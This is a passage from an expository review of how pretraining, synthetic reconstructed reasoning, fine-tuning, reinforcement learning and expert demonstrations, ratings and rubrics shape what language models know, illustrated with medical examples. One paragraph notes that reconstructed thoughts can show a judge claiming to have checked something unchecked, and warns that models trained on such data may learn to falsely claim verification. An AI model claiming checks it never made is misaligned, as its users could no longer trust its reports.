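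Other omissions are harder to fill. The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in 1966 that people know more than they can tell, and called this tacit knowledge. For example, most people can recognise a friend's face but can't explain how. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) uses the term more loosely, for tricks and choices that researchers pass on by working together and never write down. They could write many of these down, but don't bother or don't have room.

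Liu and colleagues checked 23 machine learning papers against 8,921 requirements that experts had drawn up for reproducing the results. The papers fully specified only 45.4% of the requirements. Missing settings, such as the learning rate, made up about a quarter of the gaps. Machine learning authors often expect readers to look at their code, so the share of missing details may be different in medicine or law.

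Papers also leave out failed attempts. As *XScientist* (2026) points out, someone who sees only the final successful experiment can't tell whether the result was robust or whether the researchers changed the measure of success. A model that reads thousands of such papers sees many methods that worked and few of the similar ones that failed, so it has little basis for judging how likely a new method is to work.

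Routine judgement is missing for a different reason, which is that it happens before anyone starts writing. A published case report about a patient with cirrhosis already includes how much the patient drank. A guideline includes a warning to be careful with patients who drink. Neither shows a doctor with half the facts deciding whether to recommend a dose of paracetamol or ask another question first. Transcripts of consultations and some online forums do show this, but they make up little of what people usually mean by credible sources.

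### Must experts supply the missing part?

When a text omits intermediate steps, experts don't necessarily have to supply them. Some of the worked solutions in Galactica's corpus came from a program that filled numbers into templates. More recent methods use language models to reconstruct the missing reasoning.

Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, did this for mathematical web pages. GPT-4o-mini wrote the background knowledge and reasoning that might lie behind each passage, and the researchers trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on the pages and these additions. It solved 25.4% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, compared with 5.7% for a model trained on the original pages. A model trained on pages that GPT-4o-mini had only rewritten in a step-by-step style solved 19.4%, so the reconstructed thoughts helped more than the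 change of style alone. Some of the gain must come from GPT-4o-mini's own knowledge, but a model trained on its own reconstructed thoughts also improved over three rounds.

The method also works outside mathematics. In *Mining Hidden Thoughts from Texts*, Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2025) reconstructed the thoughts behind US court opinions and behind science and mathematics texts, then continued pretraining Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter model from Google. Its MMLU score rose from 65.8% to 67.3% with the science texts alone, and to 69.1% with the same texts plus thoughts. Thoughts about legal texts even improved its answers to science questions, which suggests that the model learned a habit of reasoning more than facts about law.

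But a reconstructed thought is only a guess at what the author was thinking. In one of Ishibashi and colleagues' examples, a court explains why it will remove commercial information from a decision. In the model's version of the judge's thoughts, the judge decides to double-check whether the protective order has any exceptions, then thinks, "I don't think so". The model had only the passage, so it couldn't have checked the order. A model trained on many such examples may learn to claim it has checked things when it hasn't, which would make it sound more reliable than it is.

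Software offers a better test, because the reconstruction has to lead to a working program. In *Understanding by Reconstruction*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model simulate the planning and writing of about 300,000 existing programs, then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the results. The trained model scored 37.2% on a set of short programming tasks, compared with 34.8% for a model trained on the plain code. On tests of software engineering skills, the average rose by about one point at most. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated steps contain noise and hallucinations. To keep the simulation accurate, they replaced each file the simulating model wrote with the real, finished file, so the trained model never saw failed drafts, which are a large part of what a programmer learns from.

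Rewriting therefore works well when the text already determines the missing part, or when the rewriting model knows it from elsewhere. An addition that a mathematician skipped has only one right answer, and a fact stated in one direction can be restated in the other. A learning rate missing from a paper is different, because it records what happened in a particular experiment. A model can invent a plausible number but can't recover the real one, and neither could another expert without repeating the experiment.

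Such records are becoming easier to keep because many researchers now work with AI coding agents, and those conversations already contain their decisions and failures. Liu and colleagues built a tool that extracts them in the background. In their tests on five open-ended research tasks, records of earlier failures helped AI agents make faster progress, but could also make a capable agent less likely to try something new. This knowledge still often comes from experts, but they don't have to write demonstrations or rate answers to pass it on.

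The argument for using experts is strongest for judgement. A language model could turn the cirrhosis case report into a dialogue in which the doctor asks about alcohol, because the report mentions alcohol. Training on many such dialogues might well teach a model to ask about it. But the report doesn't show which questions the doctor considered and dropped, or what would have happened if the doctor had answered straight away. Someone who has treated many such patients has a sense of both, and data on patients' outcomes could provide some of this information too. If Polanyi was right, a doctor may not be able to write down all of this knowledge, but could still recognise which of two answers a sensible colleague would give.

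## Does post-training add knowledge or bring out what is already there?

Models store more facts than they can recall, so post-training could improve a model's answers without teaching it anything new. If post-training only improves recall, the source text matters more than the experts who write demonstrations.

### A thousand examples

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the best-known version of this view. Its "superficial alignment hypothesis" is that a model acquires its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, and that alignment (post-training) teaches it which formats to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for post-training.

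To test this, the researchers fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter base model, LLaMa, on 1,000 demonstrations, without preference ratings or reinforcement learning. They took 400 demonstrations from Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for fiction and 50 from an existing set of language tasks, and wrote the other 200 themselves.

Crowd workers then compared the model's answers to 300 prompts with those of other chatbots. They rated LIMA's answer as good or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard, and 65% with DaVinci003, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. LIMA also did better than the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples from another dataset. In a smaller experiment, filtering the Stack Exchange answers for quality helped, but adding more of them did not.

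This is good evidence that a base model needs few examples to learn to behave like an assistant. It is weaker evidence about knowledge, because the crowd workers chose the answer they preferred and may not have noticed factual errors.

### Style without accuracy

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) found that people can rate a model's answers highly even when fine-tuning has not made the model more accurate. The researchers fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT answers that people had posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the fine-tuned models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and general exam questions, the models did no better than the base models they came from, and sometimes did worse. When asked how one machine learning algorithm improves on another, the imitation model wrote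 an overview, a list of differences and a summary, just as ChatGPT had, but its answer was completely wrong.

Starting from a larger base model helped much more than adding imitation data. But training only on ChatGPT's answers to about 6,000 questions in the style of one factual test sharply raised accuracy on that test, bringing it close to ChatGPT's. Fine-tuning can therefore make a model more accurate on a task if the examples target that task, although this experiment doesn't show whether the training added facts or made stored ones easier to recall.

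Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested LIMA's data in a similar way. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on the 1,000 LIMA examples and another on 1,000 worked solutions to school mathematics problems. The first copy solved 14.7% of the test problems and the second solved 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their answers using the instructions given to LIMA's raters, it chose the first copy's answer 84.4% of the time and the second copy's 0.24% of the time.

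They also sorted the models' mistakes by type. Formatting errors had mostly gone after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling as they added thousands more. Across several tasks, accuracy P grew with the number of examples D roughly as

P ∝ D^(1/b)

where b depends on the model and the task. If b is 4, for instance, doubling the accuracy takes 16 times as many examples. Returns diminish, but they don't stop at 1,000. This counts heavily against the idea that a small set of examples is enough for every task. It doesn't show that the extra reasoning ability was new, since Llama 3 had probably read a great deal of mathematics in pretraining.

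### Lambert's view

In Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, Lambert keeps the main idea of the hypothesis but drops the word "superficial". He argues that post-training extracts and amplifies valuable behaviours already in the base model. He compares this to Formula 1, where teams start the year with a new chassis and engine, then gain much of their speed from changes to the aerodynamics. Between two versions of a small model called OLMoE Instruct, his team raised the average test score from 35 to 48 while leaving most of the pretraining untouched. On this view, bringing out a behaviour can take a lot of data and change a model profoundly, so it would be wrong to conclude from LIMA's thousand examples that post-training is superficial.

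This theory is hard to test. Lambert admits that it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new, and suggests that it is often safer to assume the model encountered it in pretraining. With trillions of tokens of pretraining text, that assumption can explain almost any result. Lambert also counts midtraining as post-training, although it adds a great deal of text. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) similarly criticises the original hypothesis for not defining "knowledge" and "capabilities" precisely.

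Facts are easier to study than skills because researchers can check whether a model could already produce a particular fact before they trained it.

### Teaching a model facts it doesn't know

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, did this with PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google. They asked the model each question with ten different sets of worked examples. For each set, they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled answers, for a total of 170 per question. They then sorted the questions into four categories.

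| Category | How the model answered | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Most probable answer always right | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? |
| Maybe known | Most probable answer sometimes right | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? |
| Weakly known | Only some random samples right | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? |
| Unknown | Never right | 36% | Where is Benedict located? |

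Next, they fine-tuned the model on training sets of equal size, each with a different share of facts the model didn't know, and tested it on other questions. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Accuracy on the test questions peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. Up to that point, removing the unknown examples from the training set made almost no difference to accuracy.

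After 50 passes the model had learned everything in its training set, and it had become worse at answering other questions. The more unknown facts the set contained, the larger the drop. A simple formula fitted the results well:

Accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · (known facts learned / all examples) − 8.3 · (unknown facts learned / all examples)

For a training set of half known and half unknown examples, the formula gives an accuracy of 40.6% when the model has learned only the known half. Accuracy falls to 36.4% once the model has also learned the unknown half, which cancels the benefit of the known examples.

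The damage extended to facts the model had known well. When the training set contained only unknown facts, accuracy on the highly known questions was 95.6% at the best stopping point and 55.8% after 50 passes. Accuracy could also fall on kinds of question that weren't in the training set. For example, learning where places are could make the model worse at naming the founders of companies. Gekhman and colleagues think the model learns a general habit of giving answers that its stored knowledge doesn't support. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites later work that found another effect, in which newly learned names become more probable even in unrelated contexts.

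The experiment covered one model and short factual questions. It also ran for fifty passes, which is a lot. LIMA's developers, for example, picked a version from between the fifth and tenth pass. The harm is probably milder in ordinary practice, but a developer who mixes many tasks can't stop training at the best moment for each one.

### What experts should write

These results cast doubt on the idea that the best demonstrations come from whoever knows most. A liver specialist might answer the paracetamol question by citing a recent audit that wasn't in the model's training data. The answer is well sourced, but it gives the model an example of stating a precise figure and a reference unconnected to anything it has stored. Enough answers like that could teach it to produce unsupported figures and references for other drugs. An expert can't avoid this by being careful, because the problem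 depends on what the model has already learned.

Developers can remove training examples that contain facts the model doesn't already know. In Gekhman and colleagues' tests, this prevented most of the harm without reducing accuracy. They also report that the developers of Llama 3 matched their examples to what the model had learned in pretraining.

The other option is to keep the question and change the answer to "I don't know". When the model didn't know the answers to half the training questions, this training led it to answer 58.7% of the test questions and get 61.8% of those right. As a share of all test questions, right answers fell from 43% to about 36%, but wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%. For medical questions, avoiding that many wrong answers is surely worth losing some right ones.

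Examples in the "maybe known" category were the most useful. Training on them gave an overall accuracy of 43.6%, compared with 40.5% for training on highly known facts. Every training set used the same format, so the choice of facts shouldn't have mattered if fine-tuning taught only format. Experts may therefore do the most good by answering questions that the model gets right some of the time.

A model can still learn new facts after pretraining. Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 on 100 news events from after its training data ended, then asked questions that required a further step, such as naming the father of the artist with the year's most streamed song. The base model answered 37% correctly. Practising multi-step questions beforehand helped the model use the new facts, raising its score to 55%. Giving this practised model the event in the prompt, instead of fine-tuning it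 on the event, worked better still, at 71%.

### What changes inside the model

If post-training mainly brings out existing knowledge, the parts of a model that hold facts should change little. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this in small open models, mainly Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

To find where a model stores a fact, researchers gave it a false statement, "The city of Seattle is in France", and replaced one piece of its internal activations with one produced by a true statement, "The city of Paris is in France". If the swap pushed the model towards judging the false statement true, that piece carried some of the relevant knowledge. Repeating this at every position gave a map of where the model stores the knowledge. For Llama, the maps before and after full post-training had correlations of at least 0.98 on all seven sets of statements. Activations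 from the base model nearly always worked in the post-trained model too, but activations from the post-trained model often failed in the base model, so post-training had also developed new ways of representing facts.

The researchers then looked for directions in the activations, as in the work on steering toxicity. The direction that separates true statements from false ones was very similar in base and post-trained models. This may help explain why chat models do better than base models on TruthfulQA, since post-training could be strengthening the effect of an existing signal on their answers. The direction for refusing harmful requests differed between the two, which suggests that post-training does more to create that behaviour.

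Post-trained models tend to be more overconfident than base models, and researchers couldn't explain why. The cause must be mostly something other than "entropy neurons", an obvious candidate because they control how widely a model spreads its probabilities, since these neurons were largely the same before and after post-training.

All this fits the elicitation view, but the statements were simple, and the base models could be expected to know most of them. The maps show that post-training leaves old facts where they were, and give little evidence about whether it can add new ones.

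### Answers lost and gained

Post-training can also make a model forget things it knew, and average scores hide this. If a model forgets one president and learns another, its score stays the same. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares nearly 30 pairs of models question by question, before and after a stage of training. It counts answers that went from right to wrong, which it calls forgetting, and answers that went from wrong to right.

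Some of these changes are luck, because the questions were mostly multiple-choice. With k options and average accuracies a (before) and a′ (after), the share of questions that would go from right to wrong by chance is

[(1 − a) / (k − 1)] · (1 − a′)

The first factor estimates the share of answers that were lucky guesses before training, and the second is the share that were wrong afterwards. On a test with four options per question and 70% accuracy both times, their product is 0.1 × 0.3, or 3%. If 12% of answers went from right to wrong, subtracting that 3% means the model forgot about 9%, even though its accuracy did not change.

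Training base models to follow instructions caused low to moderate forgetting, where moderate means 10–20% of questions. Losses were worst on questions about culture and general knowledge, and gains were largest in mathematics. Training base models to reason brought bigger gains in mathematics and logic, but moderate losses in knowledge and high losses in culture. Larger models generally forgot less.

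Post-training tends to improve skills but make models lose some facts, as the later stages of Olmo 3's training did on PopQA. But Harmon and colleagues warn that a model may still have the knowledge behind an answer it no longer gives, and that many gains come from better use of existing knowledge. Some of the apparent forgetting was a failure to follow the answer format. When asked about a president, one model specialised in programming tended to bury its answer in code, and others gave a number when the question asked for a letter.

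### Does reinforcement learning create new abilities?

The argument about skills has centred on reinforcement learning. It depends on a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem has a probability p of success, then for that problem

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Here is an invented example with two problems.

| | Success per attempt, problem A | Success per attempt, problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
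|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 96% |
| After | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is far better on a single try. But given 256 tries, the base model nearly always solves both problems, and the trained model can solve only one.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in real models on tests of mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when given a few attempts at each, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version in 128 attempts. To rule out lucky guesses, the researchers read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to 25 of the hardest school problems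 it had solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. They concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model's existing solutions more likely and narrows their range, whereas training on a stronger model's solutions can add new ones.

Some 2026 results also suggest that post-training brings out what is already there. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a short training run taught a small model to solve 29 problems it had got wrong, but the untrained model could already solve all 29 within 64 attempts. *What Broke & Why* reports that training raised the share of problems a 14-billion-parameter model solved in one attempt (pass@1) by 2.1 points, but lowered the share it solved within 64 attempts (pass@64) from 66.7% to 63.3%.

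Even if reinforcement learning added no knowledge and only turned occasional successes into regular ones, it would still make a model much more reliable. A doctor asks a question once and can't pick the right answer out of 256 attempts.

### When it does build something new

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) provide the clearest evidence for new ability in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They trained a model from scratch on letter-string puzzles, so they knew everything in its training data. The pretraining data contained only single steps, such as replacing "ae" with "c" or "bc" with "a". The harder test problems were too long to solve one step at a time within the length limit, so the model needed shortcuts, such as going straight from "bae" to "a".

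The pretrained model solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only a correctly formatted solution with the right final letter, it could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts. The researchers checked every step against the rules and found that the model had built up a stock of valid shortcuts that it reused. They got a similar result with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary pretrained language model, on simplifying logic circuits.

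They also tried fine-tuning the model on its own successful solutions, which worked faster at first and then stalled. A solution can reach the right answer despite an invalid step, and fine-tuning on it teaches the model that step too. Reinforcement learning also uses failed attempts, so it discourages steps that appear more often in them.

Why, then, did Yue and colleagues find so little that was new? A likely reason is that the most common methods learn by comparing several attempts at the same problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, set out the arithmetic. Each attempt i gets a reward rᵢ of 1 or 0, and training strengthens or weakens it according to

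advantage = (rᵢ − average reward) / (spread of rewards + a tiny constant)

If every attempt at a problem fails, every reward equals the average, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. This happens most often on the hardest problems.

In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) predicted whether small models would learn a behavior from how often they already succeeded at it. The models played a game in which a key usually opens a chest, but after two failures it is better to try a hammer. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers calculated how many groups of attempts would include at least one success with the hammer. With about 35 such groups, a run had an even chance of learning to switch. When the pretraining games had shown the switch in only 1 of 232 decisions after two failures, no run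 learned it with the normal amount of training. With four to eight times as much, 15 of 20 did, so some abilities that seem out of reach may only need longer training.

More informative rewards can also help. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes a behaviour that a base model produced about 0.5% of the time. Training with sparse rewards failed, but denser rewards raised the rate to nearly 50%.

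### How much depends on pretraining

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, measured how pretraining affects the returns to reinforcement learning. They used chess, where a program can check every move. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on sample lines of play, and then rewarded them for solving puzzles. The share of puzzles solved on the first try, R, followed

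R = f(L) + g(N, T) · (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C₀)

L is the pretraining loss, N the model's size, T the number of pretraining tokens, C the computing power used for reinforcement learning, and C₀ a fixed reference amount. The first term means a model that predicted human games better ended up solving more puzzles. The second means models pretrained on more games also improved faster. The same pattern appeared when the researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter language model on mathematics.

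On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened right moves that the model already favoured. On hard ones, it sometimes lifted a right move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three, but it also reinforced wrong moves, which hurts reliability because the model then repeats the same mistakes more consistently. The 5% cut-off is fairly generous, because a move with a probability of 4% has almost an even chance of appearing in 16 attempts. Yue and colleagues would therefore count some of these "discoveries" as existing ability.

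### What the 2026 results settle

It is settled that reinforcement learning can teach a model working procedures that its base model almost never produces, though in many ordinary training runs it doesn't. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, attributes the difference to what the base model can already do. If it occasionally produces whole solutions, training makes them more frequent. If it has the component skills but hardly ever combines them, training can teach the combination, provided some complete attempts succeed. If it lacks the skills, it probably needs more teaching first.

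It is still unclear how much of the ability of today's leading models came from reinforcement learning. The controlled experiments used small models and artificial tasks. Evidence from longer training is mixed. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) cites a project, ProRL, in which models gained new abilities on some difficult tasks and plateaued on others.

A few good examples can be enough for a model to start solving problems it has always failed. Cai and colleagues looked for mathematics problems that a model either barely solved or narrowly failed to solve in 256 attempts. In each of three rounds, they picked 20 of these problems, fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions, and then resumed reinforcement learning. Across five models, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

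This seems to contradict Gekhman and colleagues, who found that examples beyond a model's knowledge do harm. The results probably differ because a model can rebuild a method from skills it already has and practise it on other problems. It can't work out Benedict's location from anything else it knows. Expert demonstrations are therefore better for teaching a model how to approach a question than for teaching it an obscure fact.

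## What do expert demonstrations, ratings and rubrics add?

People with no special expertise can teach a model a great deal, as OpenAI found with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the researchers hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a company that sells training data. They chose people who were good at recognising sensitive content and who usually agreed with them about which answers were better. The screening test didn't cover medicine, law or any other subject. The researchers generally told contractors to skip an evaluation if they lacked the expertise for it.

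### From rankings to a reward

The contractors wrote demonstrations, which the researchers used to fine-tune GPT-3. The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. Ranking collects preference ratings efficiently, because ranking nine answers produces 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser.

Next, the researchers trained a reward model to give every answer a score, r, that fits these choices. They used a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

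P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose answers A and B both give 2 g as the daily limit for paracetamol in cirrhosis, but only A also asks about alcohol. If the reward model scores A 2.0 and B 0.5, the difference of 1.5 gives a predicted 82% chance that a rater prefers A. As in pretraining, the loss is larger when the actual outcome was predicted to be less likely. It is 0.20 if the rater picks A and 1.70 if the rater picks B, so picking B changes the scores much more.

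Adding 10 to both answers' scores would not change what the reward model learns, because training uses only the difference between the two scores. A rating therefore shows which answer is better, but not whether either is good. If both answers give a dangerous dose, the reward model still learns to prefer one of them.

Finally, the researchers used reinforcement learning to shift the fine-tuned model towards high-scoring answers. With p for the probability that the model now gives an answer and p₀ for the probability before this stage, each answer's reward was

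reward = r − β log (p / p₀)

The second term penalises answers that have become much more probable than they were before this stage of training. Without it, the model could start producing strange text that the reward model scores too highly.

Contractors preferred the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the original GPT-3, with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 had a prompt designed to help it follow instructions. People who hadn't produced any of the training data had similar preferences. The training took less than 2% of the computing power used to pretrain GPT-3.

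InstructGPT was also more truthful than GPT-3. On tasks such as summarising, where the model should use only the information in a supplied text, it made something up about half as often (21% of the time, compared with 41%). A careful reader can catch these errors by comparing the answer with the text, but a contractor couldn't check a dose of paracetamol that way without a supplied text.

The feedback was also less effective at teaching the model when to express uncertainty. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that the result can't be predicted accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect they caused this by telling contractors to reward humility. Raters who know a subject can more easily tell warranted doubt from needless hedging.

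### Sixty-five answers from clinicians

Google's Med-PaLM is the best-known test of what a few expert demonstrations can do. In *Large language models encode clinical knowledge*, Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2023) started with Flan-PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model that Google had fine-tuned on a wide range of general tasks. Flan-PaLM correctly answered 67.6% of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, a record at the time, but its longer answers to patients' questions were often poor.

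Five clinicians from the US and UK wrote sample answers to such questions and kept the 65 they considered good examples. The researchers turned Flan-PaLM into Med-PaLM without changing any of its parameters. They used the examples to learn a short series of numerical vectors, which the program places in front of every prompt as a kind of instruction.

To test it, the researchers had clinicians answer 140 other questions that patients might ask. Nine other clinicians then rated these answers and those from both models, without knowing who or what had written them.

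| Clinicians' judgement of the answer | Flan-PaLM | Med-PaLM | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with scientific consensus | 61.9% | 92.6% | 92.9% |
| Could lead to harm | 29.7% | 5.9% | 5.7% |
| Omits important information | 47.6% | 15.3% | 11.1% |
| Shows correct recall of medical knowledge | 76.3% | 95.4% | 97.8% |
| Contains incorrect or inappropriate content | 16.1% | 18.7% | 1.4% |

On the first two measures, 65 examples nearly closed the gap with clinicians. Since the model's parameters stayed the same and 65 answers can't contain much medical information, Med-PaLM must have relied mostly on knowledge already in Flan-PaLM.

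The last row is less encouraging, with a rise from 16.1% to 18.7%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that Med-PaLM learned to write more detailed answers, which leave out less but give more opportunities for error. The rise amounts to only about four answers, though, so it may be chance. The gap between Med-PaLM's 18.7% and the clinicians' 1.4% is too large to be chance. The demonstrations taught the model to cover what a doctor would, but it still added material that didn't belong in the answers.

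The way the clinicians selected examples may have contributed to this. They usually dropped a question when they couldn't write an ideal answer, for instance because nobody knew the information it asked for. Dropping these questions removes the examples that would show a model how to say that something is unknown.

Only one clinician rated each answer. The study also didn't compare Med-PaLM with a version trained on 65 careful answers written by laypeople using a good reference work. The expert demonstrations worked very well, but some of the improvement may have come from seeing thorough answers of any kind, so the experiment doesn't establish how much the writers' medical training mattered.

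### Scoring one answer with a rubric

When experts write a rubric, they have to state why one answer is better than another, which a preference rating doesn't record. Here is an invented rubric for the paracetamol question, applied to an answer that gives 2 g as the usual limit and suggests ibuprofen if that isn't enough.

| Criterion | Points | Met? | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives 2 g a day as the usual limit | +5 | Yes | 5 |
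| Asks about alcohol | +4 | No | 0 |
| Explains that the evidence for the limit is thin | +1 | No | 0 |
| Suggests ibuprofen | −4 | Yes | −4 |
| Calls 4 g safe for everyone with cirrhosis | −10 | No | 0 |

The total is 1 point. To turn it into a reward, divide by the number of positive points available:

reward = points earned / positive points available = 1 / 10 = 0.1

Suppose the model's four attempts score 0.1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9. The average is 0.5, so reinforcement learning makes the 0.9 answer more likely and the 0.1 answer less likely. If a program passed only perfect answers, all four would fail and the model would learn nothing from them.

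Points can also offset one another, which can let an unsafe answer outscore a safe one. An answer that meets all three positive criteria but suggests ibuprofen scores 0.6, while a safe answer that only states the limit scores 0.5. *ClinConsensus* (2026) describes a Chinese medical test that instead sets a minimum for how much an answer must cover, so that strength on one point can't make up for failure on another.

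Writing rubrics is slow, but a language model can then apply them to any number of answers. OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, works this way. *Dissecting HealthBench* counts 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, developed by 262 physicians across 60 countries. Language models wrote most of the conversations, and the median conversation has 11 criteria. Other researchers can reuse these rubrics. In *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), GPT-4.1 applied HealthBench rubrics to 3,474 of the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results, checking 41,180 criteria in all. About 30% of these criteria described something the answer should avoid.

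### Do physicians agree with one another?

A rubric is only useful as a standard if physicians agree on whether an answer meets it. OpenAI tested for this agreement on 34 general criteria that apply to many of the conversations. Two to five physicians judged whether an answer met a criterion in each of 29,511 cases.

*MeditronFO* (2026) measures their agreement with a statistic called macro F1. For each label ("met" and "not met"), P is the share of one physician's labels that the others also chose, R is the share of the others' labels that this physician also chose, and

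F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two labels. Perfect agreement scores 1, and random labelling scores about 0.5. The physicians scored 0.672 against each other, so they agreed only moderately, even though each criterion was a yes-or-no question. Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, scored 0.698 against the same physicians. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports a similar result for GPT-4.1, which agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with each other.

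This makes it reasonable to use a model as the grader, but the choice of grader affects the scores. *MeditronFO* reports that the scores Gemma gave on the general criteria were 6.4 points lower than those OpenAI published for the same model. A model trained on rubric scores is therefore trained partly on the grader's scoring tendencies.

Experts also disagree when they give preference ratings. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) describes a blinded comparison of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenEvidence. Physicians who judged the same pair of models on the same question agreed 74–77% of the time. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The tasks were different, so the two rates aren't directly comparable, but the physicians' rate shows that hiring specialists doesn't eliminate disagreement.

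### Can physicians still improve a model's answers?

OpenAI also asked physicians to write their own answers to HealthBench conversations, some from scratch and some by editing a model's answer. According to The Decoder, physicians could improve the answers of models from September 2024, but those writing unaided scored lowest. By April 2025, unedited answers from OpenAI's newest models, o3 and GPT-4.1, outscored the physicians' answers. National Law Review's *HealthBench* (2025) also reports that physicians could improve on older models' answers but, unaided, did worse than the most advanced models.

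Doctors may still have more to teach than this result suggests. Thorough answers score well on a rubric with eleven criteria, and a chatbot can produce one in seconds. Doctors seldom write long answers to strangers, and they may leave out points they would raise in conversation. OpenAI also built the test, the grader and the winning models, which is a reason to look for evidence from elsewhere.

The other evidence is mixed. *Process-Oriented, Behaviorally Anchored Assessment of Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* summarises two randomised trials. In one, access to a language model didn't improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, and the model alone beat them by 16%. In the other, on complex heart cases, specialists preferred the assessments of cardiologists helped by a medical AI system 46.7% of the time and those of unaided cardiologists 32.7% of the time.

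In HealthBench, models scored higher than physicians on criteria that physicians had written, which shows that writing a good answer and knowing what it should contain are separate skills. Expert demonstrations lose much of their value once a model writes better answers than the expert. An expert's criteria could remain useful for longer, because a model can score well overall and still miss a point that a doctor would insist on.

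### Did the criteria come from the experts or from their books?

Credible sources could supply the same standard as physicians if physicians' criteria mostly repeat what guidelines say. *Position* (2026) compared official guidelines with the 1,135 criteria in HealthBench Professional, the version built around clinicians' questions. The researchers set aside 150 criteria that weren't clinical, such as those about formatting or asking for more context. They found a supporting guideline passage for 881 of the remaining 985, or 89%. The guidelines didn't cover the subject of 67 criteria, contradicted 28, and noted a lack of evidence or consensus for nine. A language model did most of the matching, and the researchers' conservative estimate is 86%.

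So most of the medical content in these rubrics was available in credible sources. This supports *GAPS* (2025), which generates its rubrics from guidelines. *GAPS* objects that HealthBench's physicians wrote and weighted their criteria without stating their evidence.

But the physicians decided which of all the points in a guideline matter for a particular patient, which is much harder than finding a sentence that supports a criterion. They also wrote criteria about seeking context, which the researchers had to set aside before comparing the rest with guidelines.

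### Training on rubrics

HealthBench was designed as a test, but developers soon began to use rubrics for training. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 20,000 medical questions. GPT-4o wrote a rubric for each question from a reference answer. The small model produced 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o-mini scored them.

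The researchers tried adding up the criteria with fixed weights, as in the paracetamol example, but showing the grader the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10 worked better. On HealthBench, models trained this way scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than models trained on ratings from a grader that had no rubric. On a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, the gain was 7%. A generic checklist used for every question, with items such as "response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for each question.

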